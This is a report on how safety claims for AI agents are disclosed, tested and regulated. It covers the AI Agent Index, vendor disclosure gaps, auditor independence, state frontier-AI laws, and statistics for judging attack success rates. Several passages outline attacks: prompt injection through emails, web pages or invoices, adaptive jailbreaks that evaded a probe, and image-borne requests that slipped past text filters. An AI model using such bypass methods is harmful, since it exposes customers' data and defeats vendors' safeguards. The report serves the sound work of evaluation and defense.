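None of these cases can be turned into an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many attacks were attempted. EchoLeak shows that there was one route through Copilot's guardrails. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how many hostile emails those guardrails had already stopped, and Microsoft can count only the attacks it detected. Similarly, a company's statement that a flaw affected no customers depends on what its logs recorded and on whether a theft would have looked different from normal use.

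The number of published flaws is also a poor way to compare vendors. Researchers concentrate on well-known products, and a company that pays for reports and publishes its fixes will seem to have more problems than one that does neither. Some incidents become public only because the consequences are too serious to hide. ABC News notes that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Others become public because a company's defenses worked, as when Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Neither group includes attempts that succeeded unnoticed.

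## Surveys of disclosure: what vendors publish and who may check it

The public learns of vendors' test results as unevenly as it learns of incidents. Each company decides which tests to run on its agent, which results to release and how much to help outsiders check them. Surveys have found that agent developers publish plenty about what their products can do and much less about how safely they do it.

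### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and cope with loosely worded tasks. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. And it needed a large audience, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in industry safety efforts. The final list has 12 chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

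Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public information. Each person handled the same fields for all 30 agents to keep standards consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They resolved discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments.

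The researchers found no information for 56% of entries in the eight safety fields, compared with 17% across all fields. Business platforms had the largest share of missing safety entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

| What the researchers found in public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a program for reporting flaws | 18 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
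| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Third-party testing | 3 |

The three agents with documented third-party testing were Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. According to the AI Agent Index website, vendors disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous in the Index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation or outside test of it, although Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection. HubSpot reported that a security company had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gave no method or results.

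Staufer and colleagues see this as a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles but disclose only selected evidence. The Index can't show how often companies do this deliberately. An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information, so a company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or shown them to business customers under a confidentiality agreement. A full set of documents doesn't show that an agent resists attack either, and the researchers ran no tests of their own.

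Most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, often one made by another company. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. A model's system card is a poor substitute for a test of the agent, because the agent may be safer than the card suggests if its maker has added filters and containment, or less safe if its maker has connected it to a company's email and payment systems.

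The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information on capabilities and little on safety. The two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved, because the second covers fewer agents and uses different criteria. The second edition is almost a year out of date and predates the figures Anthropic published for auto mode.

### Comparing the largest developers

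The companies that make the leading models publish much more than most agent developers, but they differ from one another. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and the most transparency. It also criticizes Anthropic for weakening an earlier commitment to pause development in some circumstances.

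eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains how the institute arrived at its grades. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. No company scored above C+. The grades cover subjects as broad as governance and existential safety, so a buyer can't use them to predict how often an attacker would hijack a particular agent.

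Details about outside testing are more useful than grades. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists CAISI, UK AISI and Microsoft's red team among those who tested OpenAI's models before release. The longest continuous access any outside tester had was two to three weeks. Some testers used the ordinary product with its filters on, while others also had versions with the filters off or without safety training.

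Only tests run with the filters on can measure how well the filters resist bypass attempts. If a system card mentions "external testing" without specifying what the testers had access to, readers can't tell whether anyone tried to bypass the complete set of guardrails.

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* warns that companies are disclosing less about their models, which makes it harder for buyers to compare products beyond their surface features.

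### How an accurate figure becomes a misleading claim

Customers can believe more than the evidence supports even when a vendor is honest. The vendor's engineers may do a good job of testing whether a new version resists old attacks better than the last one. A customer who wants to know whether a stranger's email could make the agent send out private files may mistake the result of that test for an answer.

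The vendor also picks the configuration and the comparison. It tends to test its product with the settings it recommends, which it knows better than a rival's. It also usually has several true results to choose from. Suppose an agent's real attack success rate is 5%, and ten teams each run 100 independent attempts against it. There is about a 72% chance that at least one team will measure 2% or less. If the marketing department then publishes the lowest figure, it will be a real measurement but far below the true rate.

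The figure then loses its caveats as it is repeated. A technical report may state the number of attempts, the model version and the age of the attacks. The launch announcement might keep one of these details, and a headline or a salesperson's slide usually has room only for the figure. This happened to the zero in the auto mode evaluation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state what risk they are testing for and what kind of user the test represents, because readers need this context to interpret the result.

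Finally, the product changes after the test. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A vendor can change the model, the filter's threshold or the list of trusted sites without changing the product's name, and the old figure may stay on the website. Surveys also go out of date. Cambridge's announcement of the Agent Index reports five agents with known security incidents or concerns, but the revised paper reports eight.

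Buyers have reason to treat vendors' figures with caution, because a good figure helps sell a product. But publishing more also exposes a vendor to more criticism. Claude Code was the only agent in the Index with information in all eight safety fields. Critics could discuss its classifier's 17% miss rate because Anthropic had published it, and the Future of Life Institute could criticize Anthropic's change of policy because the earlier commitment was public.

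A company that discloses little can still have its safety problems reported. Manus had information in only one of the eight safety fields, yet it appears on the Index's list of agents with known incidents or reported concerns. When a vendor doesn't publish a miss rate, buyers should ask for it rather than assume it is low.

### Several kinds of independence

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organization Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Hiring an outside tester only partly addresses this complaint, because a tester can be independent in some respects but not others.

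Trajectory Labs chose its own attacks on Claude Code, but Anthropic paid for the work. OpenAI, not CAISI, published the description of what CAISI, a government body, found in ChatGPT Agent. The GAO published its own report but had only ordinary user accounts.

Who pays for testing matters because a tester who wants another contract has a reason to please the client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding for outside tests unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make each tester less dependent on the company it examines. But the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, so the industry as a whole would still be paying its own examiners. Some evaluators have raised large sums on their own, including METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates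 AI models, which announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August.

The choice of attacks can matter even more than payment. A tester given the vendor's list of attacks can check the vendor's count but won't learn whether a different attack would work. The same is true of a tester who may write new attacks but has to stop after one round.

If a vendor can veto publication, the public record may contain only successes, even if every test in it was sound. Some limits on publication are reasonable, since a working attack on a filter for biological weapons could help a criminal. Reviewers can still disclose that something is missing. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, METR states that it saw five passages left out of the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more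 than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, so readers can see where they have to take its word.

A tester's access determines which questions they can answer. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about an organization that sets standards for AI audits, reports that independent auditors usually get only the public interface to a model and often examine the model apart from the product that uses it. This access is enough to show that an attack works, but often not enough to show which layer failed or how many similar attacks would get through. Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, because evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

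Outside researchers also need protection from bans and lawsuits. Testing a guardrail often looks the same as misusing the product, so a researcher may lose an account during a study. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this by getting Anthropic's approval first, but a company can refuse to give it. A safe harbor would instead be a standing promise not to ban or sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows published rules. Of the 30 agents, 18 had reporting programs, which are a start, but such a program may cover only conventional software flaws or forbid researchers to publish until the company agrees.

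### The case for and against commissioned tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method and supply expertise that the developer lacks. The forum represents the developers who commission such tests, but its argument has some merit. A commissioned tester can examine a product with the filters on and off, and report weaknesses in time to fix them before release. Apollo's pilot with Anthropic measurably improved auto mode's classifier. An uninvited researcher could have shown that the classifier missed some attacks, but would have found it harder to measure how much a fix helped on attacks the developer had never seen.

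The argument against commissioned tests is that the client controls too many of the test conditions. It can choose a lenient tester, ask an easy question, set a short deadline or commission a second test when the first goes badly. None of this requires the tester to be dishonest. Uninvited testers avoid these pressures but have their own incentives. A dramatic bypass brings attention to a researcher and customers to a security company, while a week of failed attacks rarely gets published.

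Neither kind of test can replace the other. A commissioned test becomes much more credible if the tester chooses the attacks and if both sides agree, before anyone knows the result, that the tester may publish it. Without those terms, the vendor's funding is a good reason to doubt the result.

### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Skadden, compares them. The main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds details on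 audits and whistleblowers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| People killed or seriously hurt for a risk to count as catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes, and broader than California's |
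| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an outside auditor to check a company's compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed seven weeks before the governor signed the law, bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits tying the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor must see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days, but may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

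The company still chooses and pays its auditor every year, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. The audit checks whether the company has followed the law, which includes following its own safety framework, but it doesn't require the auditor to attack the guardrails. A company that promised modest tests and carried them out could pass even if a skilled attacker could quickly get past its filters.

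NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no recognized standards or certified auditors exist for this work, even though companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. This is a serious practical problem, because reports will be hard to compare if every auditor invents a method. But auditors and standards are unlikely to appear without demand for them, and the law gives the industry about 18 months to prepare.

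The definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which leaves out most of the failures that worry agents' customers. A hijacked agent that steals one company's customer records would normally do far less damage than that. A business that builds an agent on another company's model and doesn't train a frontier model itself has no duties under the Illinois law. The business platforms with the largest gaps in the Agent Index may therefore have little new to disclose.

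The amendment also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who work on critical safety risks. Outsiders may report incidents to the state, but that doesn't permit them to test a product.

Cooley (2026), another law firm, points out that Illinois is not alone in wanting outside review. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, calls for independent outside evaluations unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also commit to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not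 to retaliate against them for their testing or findings if the evaluators follow certain conditions. These commitments come closer to a safe harbor than anything in the Illinois amendment, but they cover a limited group of evaluators and concern large-scale risks.

### The FTC's inquiries

Everyday safety claims may matter more under consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A true statement can still be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. A vendor that quotes a real attack success rate without its main caveat could therefore have a legal problem as well as a scientific one.

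The FTC opened a probe of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use these records to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

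On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, an evaluator. The agency has not announced a finding that Anthropic or OpenAI misled anyone. Investigating an evaluator could reveal any conflict of interest, but the cost of responding could discourage smaller groups from testing.

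### Anthropic's release pause and the call for mandatory tests

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules stricter than any of these state laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which a regulator can ground, and proposed mandatory third-party testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favoritism. The testers could be a public agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

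In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for federal law. One is testing and auditing, and another is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun embedding evaluators, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names them as METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The arrangement could solve much of the access problem, but other outsiders will still need to know what these evaluators may publish and who can end their contracts.

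Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. It had separately limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

This release pause has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers are good enough. Press accounts partly confused it with another decision in the same essay, which was to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing the latest model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly calls it a training delay.

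The pause is better evidence of concern about safety than a favorable score would be, because Anthropic is giving up sales and in effect admitting a weakness. But Anthropic set the standard, measured its own classifiers against it, and will decide when they pass. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei gives neither the classifiers' miss rate nor the rate they must reach, so outsiders can't tell from it how large the shortfall is or check whether Anthropic has fixed it.

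Mandatory testing would move part of that decision elsewhere. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic's approach as inadequate, agrees on both points.

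Amodei's four risks, like the state laws, concern disasters. Customers would learn little from a test for biological misuse about whether a malicious invoice could make an accounting agent pay the wrong person. To find out, they would still have to get the evidence from the vendor, pay for a test or rely on researchers who may need the vendor's permission to investigate.

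## What an independent test must show before a claim is credible

A customer can believe a test report, whether it comes from the vendor, a hired tester or an uninvited researcher, if it rules out the usual ways an accurate figure can mislead. For example, the attacker may have been weak, the setting may have been unusual, or the judge may have missed successful attacks.

### A claim that could be false

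A vendor that says only "our agent is secure" can answer any successful attack by saying that it meant something else. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim more strictly, as one that names a system, the conditions it will face, the behavior it will maintain and the criterion for judging success. A tester could disprove, for example, the claim that instructions planted on a supplier's web page will make the agent reading it send company records to an outsider in fewer than 1% of attempts.

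Evidence for one safety claim does not prove another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that writes AI tests, treats safety on ordinary harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. Two systems can score about the same on ordinary harmful requests and differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks.

The tester should also set the pass mark before seeing any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria in advance, as many scientists do. Otherwise a tester who tries a dozen attack goals can later dismiss the two that worked as unimportant.

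The claim also needs a threat model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, lists what a threat model should specify, including what the attacker can reach, what they can read or alter, and how many queries they can make. For the supplier's page, the attacker might be someone who can edit the page, owns a copy of the product to practice on, has read its public documentation, and can spend 40 hours and $2,000. Without such limits, a vendor can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and nobody can tell how strongly a failed attack supports the claim.

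### The product as customers run it

A test result applies to one version of a product with particular settings, so a test report should record both. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking of models by jailbreak cost, lists each model's name, the week of the test, how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the maximum length of its answers. The amount of reasoning matters because models that reason longer are generally harder to jailbreak. But Timm and colleagues sent their messages directly to the models and gave them no tools, so the results don't show how an agent built on the same model would behave.

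For an agent, the record should also include the harness, the tools, the permission mode, the list of trusted sites and the agent's credentials. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", meaning changes to such settings while the model stays the same. They also warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe product, as in the US government's test of ChatGPT Agent.

One result per model is therefore not enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major way of deploying a model, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. The 128 practitioners whom Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed about robustness audits also raised the problem that products depend on outside components. A business that builds its agent on another company's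 model may not control when that model changes.

### Attackers who adapt within stated limits

By the standard of *Towards Safe World Models*, a study that tests only a fixed attack against a fixed defense cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defense or can keep trying. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends reporting results for both fixed and adaptive attacks.

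A defense can still look stronger than it is if it is tested against only one adaptive attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, one attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard and 3% of the time against the best one, a classifier. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier with a thirtieth of the search budget. A second safeguard, a probe, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the adapted attacks, which had moved its readings into the range for harmless prompts.

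The report should therefore state how many people attacked the product, what methods they used, how much time, money and computing power they spent, and how many queries they made. It should also state whether they knew how the defense worked and whether they could see which layer had stopped them. Finally, it should include the number of ideas that failed, which uninvited researchers often leave out.

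The testers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest paying them large bonuses for getting past the safeguards and excluding anyone with shares in the developer. The testers should have at least as much information and money as the attackers they stand in for. They should be allowed to search the internet for new jailbreaks or buy them, since a criminal could do the same.

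### Zero successes, and three in five

When no attack succeeds, the true attack success rate may still be above zero. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

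If the true rate were higher than this, *n* failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

In the comparison of Claude Code with Codex, testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on. If all 720 runs for a model were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.42%. But repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. If the ten runs always agreed, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 4.1%.

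The correlation between repeated runs, ρ, is 0 when the runs are independent and 1 when they always agree. The 720 runs give about as much information as 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent runs.

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The test can't show which row is right, because when every run fails, the results look the same whether or not the runs are related. In Gray Swan's injection contest, attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time but far from always, so the right figure is probably between the extremes, though a cautious reader should still use 4.1%.

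Repeating the same 72 scenarios can't bring the cautious upper bound on the attack success rate below 4.1%, so a tester who wants a lower figure needs more scenarios. Supporting a claim of "under 1%" takes 299 independent scenarios without a successful attack, and "under 0.1%" takes 2,995.

Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test. The calculation treats the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks that matter to the reader, but the testers had developed them against an older Claude model. Johann Rehberger's attack targeted the current product and came from a different population, so its three successes in five runs don't contradict either bound.

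The range of about 15% to 95% for those three successes in five runs is a two-sided 95% interval. If the true rate were below that range, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above it, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. Measuring a rate near 60% to within ten percentage points would take about 90 runs, but these five are more than enough to prove that a working attack exists. If an attack's true success rate were 0.42%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

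A few successful attacks can disprove the claim that no attack works, but showing that few attacks work requires hundreds of varied attempts that fail.

### Results with each layer removed

Testing the whole stack shows how well a customer's deployment would resist attacks, but not which layer stopped them. To identify the layer, a tester runs the attacks with every layer on, then switches the layers off one at a time and compares the attack success rates. The tester also needs a run with all the added guardrails off, because if the model alone resists nearly everything, as it did in the Claude Code comparison, the test can reveal very little about the guardrails.

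Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a simple way to separate the filter's contribution from the model's. A filter that blocks a request sends a fixed refusal in place of the model's answer, so a tester can count those refusals separately from the model's own. The researchers put the same text filter in front of two models that accept both text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each test.

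| What the filter received | Refusals by the filter | Refusals by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the last of the three tests, the researchers showed the filter the request without its disguise, which could never happen in a real product. They did this to reproduce a mistake they had found in published evaluations. The mistake is easy to make because some testing software doesn't distinguish the text an attacker sent from the request hidden in it. An ordinary results table would describe this test in the same way as the other two.

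In another test by Zhang and colleagues, two defended systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests sent as images. The filter produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second, so a customer who chose the second filter would be relying entirely on the model. When the researchers used a model that often complied with such requests, the first filter reduced attack success from 60% to 2%, while two text-only filters left it at 59% and 61%. They note that a filter's share of refusals does not measure how much harm it prevents. To measure that, a tester needs the attack success rate without the filter.

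Removing one layer at a time can also mislead. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time with no filters, 5% with either of two filters alone, and 4% with both. Removing either filter raises the rate by only one point, so each looks almost worthless, yet together they reduce it by 36 points. Testers should also measure each layer by itself.

The attackers should adapt again after each layer is removed. In Anthropic's first classifier test, for example, many participants weakened their questions to get past the filters, which they would have had no reason to do if they had known the filters were off.

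Testing each layer separately cannot replace testing them together. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the results for individual safeguards to predict how often attacks would beat the full stack, and the prediction was too low in every comparison precise enough to judge. One reason is that some layers change the input to later ones.

Some layers, such as account bans and containment, need their own tests. If a company keeps banning its testers, they spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues would let testers continue, tell them when they would have been banned, and add a time penalty. A second team would measure how long it takes to get a new account. Containment goes untested when the model resists the attacks, so the tester can assume the model is completely fooled, take the agent's place, and try to reach each thing the sandbox or network rules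 are supposed to protect.

### False alarms, lost usefulness and the judge

Testers need harmless inputs to find out whether a filter can tell an attack from ordinary work. The text filters in Zhang and colleagues' study blocked none of 100 harmful requests sent as images and none of 200 harmless ones, half of which were written to look suspicious. The images never reached the filters, so making the filters more accurate would not have helped.

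A false alarm rate measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but that rate did not hold on other harmless collections. A company that processes insurance claims should ask for a test on insurance claims. The test report should also show how many ordinary tasks the agent finishes with and without the guardrails, how often it stops for approval, and how much time the checks add.

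The tester must also check how accurately the person or automated judge decides whether an attack worked. Timm and colleagues had five members of their team label 600 responses by hand, and a second person labeled a fifth of them. When checked against these labels, their automated judge counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

That second error matters because of the pass mark. A jailbreak counted as universal if the judge scored it as working on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. A jailbreak that really worked on all 72 would score 76.4% on average, just above the pass mark. If the judge's misses were independent, such a jailbreak would fall below 75% about one time in three.

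Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they found, and the large gap between the strongest and weakest models is unlikely to come from judging errors. But the estimate of missed successes comes mainly from Grok and Gemini, because the Claude and GPT models in the sample were rarely jailbroken, so it is least certain for the models with the best results. People should read some of the attempts recorded as failures as well as the successes, especially when a report claims zero successes.

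### Retests after changes

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. They think a conclusion could become misleading within days or weeks. Testers should retest an agent whenever it gets a new model, a looser filter, an extra tool or a longer list of trusted sites.

Rerunning the old attacks takes little effort and can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. It won't reveal new weaknesses, so a large change also needs another round of testing with attackers who adapt. For either test to work, vendors have to announce their changes instead of updating models silently.

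### How published standards compare

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for a developer. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and explains why all this is enough. The evidence can come from attacks on the whole stack or on single components, and the institute advises using outsiders to gather or assess it.

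The steps cover much of what a credible test needs, but the developer writes the requirements and decides whether the evidence meets them. The AI Security Institute sees value in letting outsiders criticize that decision and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. Its principles concern users who seek harmful help, so a company worried about a stranger hijacking its agent would have to adapt them.

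The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom worked at the institute, adds a numerical threshold. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim in this example is that an AI assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold, *T*. The supporting claims are that the assistant adds serious risk in only one way, that the safeguards keep this risk below *T*, and that they will stay in place.

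To test the second of these claims, the developer measures how long paid attackers need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Let *Q* be the number of requests a would-be attacker makes per day with an unguarded model, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of causing the harm after working for time *t*, then

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

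For example, 100 requests at five a day take 20 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 80 days as after 20 days without them. Experts then estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. Multiplying these together gives the expected harm, which the developer compares with the harm expected if the assistant did not exist.

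This connects a test result to a decision better than an attack success rate can. The developer also keeps testing after release and promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In the paper's example simulation, risk takes three months to pass the threshold after someone finds a universal jailbreak, so a fix within a month would come in time.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, many of them expert guesses. Their argument covers only novices with less than $30,000 and leaves open how to handle harm that happens within days. A hijacked agent can send out a customer database in seconds, so the argument would need a different structure for most of the attacks that worry agents' customers. It also doesn't address harmless requests that the safeguards refuse.

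Brundage and colleagues concentrate on how much an auditor can verify. They describe four levels of assurance.

| Level | Typical work | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks of testing one system, with the option of switching off its classifiers | Differences between company documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months of testing, including removal of any safeguard, repeats of some company tests, and a check that the tested model is the one customers get | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
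| 3 | Years of monitoring, with access to everything relevant | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks designed to catch a company that cheats | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They consider the first level achievable now and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two are not yet feasible. The proposal is the strongest of the three on access, settings and expiry dates, and is broad enough to include agent hijacking. However, it sets no pass marks, and they acknowledge that no accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for such audits. It is also meant for developers of the most advanced models. A small company that builds an agent on someone else's model could hardly afford even the first level.

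Timm and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which specifies common jailbreak techniques that a model should resist. This makes products easy to compare, but the first version doesn't cover agents or attacks that adapt to the target. GovAI observes that current evaluations focus on safeguards around the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. A customer who wants to know whether malicious instructions in an invoice can hijack an accounting agent will have to combine parts of several standards.

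### Objections to the standard

An independent test can provide evidence on what customers need to know, which is whether an attacker with a certain amount of time, money and access is likely to succeed. No test can prove a language model secure, because the model accepts almost any text and nobody can list all the possible attacks, but customers rarely need such proof. Some researchers doubt for the same reason that any test can mean much. Rando and colleagues contrast language models with older work on image recognition, in which researchers could compare defenses fairly because they limited how far an attacker could change each pixel.

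Failing a test is also stronger evidence than passing one. Timm and colleagues state that a model that meets their standard may still be insecure, whereas one that fails it certainly lacks state-of-the-art protection. A standard that can only identify bad products is still useful to buyers. The objection does count against relying on tests alone, especially where a single successful attack would be disastrous. In those cases, the vendor should limit what the agent can do, and the tester should examine those limits.

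Cost is a harder problem. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching for them against every target would have been too expensive. Even with fixed attacks, testing all 1,500 prepared combinations on all 360 harmful requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million trials. The researchers started with 40 requests, which took 240,000 trials, and continued only with the combinations that looked promising.

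Adaptive tests can be selective in the same way. The second attack in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study changed the verdict on the best safeguard with a small fraction of the first attack's budget. A vendor that can't pay for adaptive attackers can also make a narrower claim that costs less to test. It can honestly report that its product resisted 100 known attacks, but it should not advertise that result as protection against determined criminals.

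Publishing details can help attackers, especially details that show which layer is weakest. Timm and colleagues therefore published overall results but withheld working jailbreaks. They gave the affected companies the full report before release, and offer it to governments and established researchers on request. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits, in which the company publishes a summary and the auditor confirms that it is fair.

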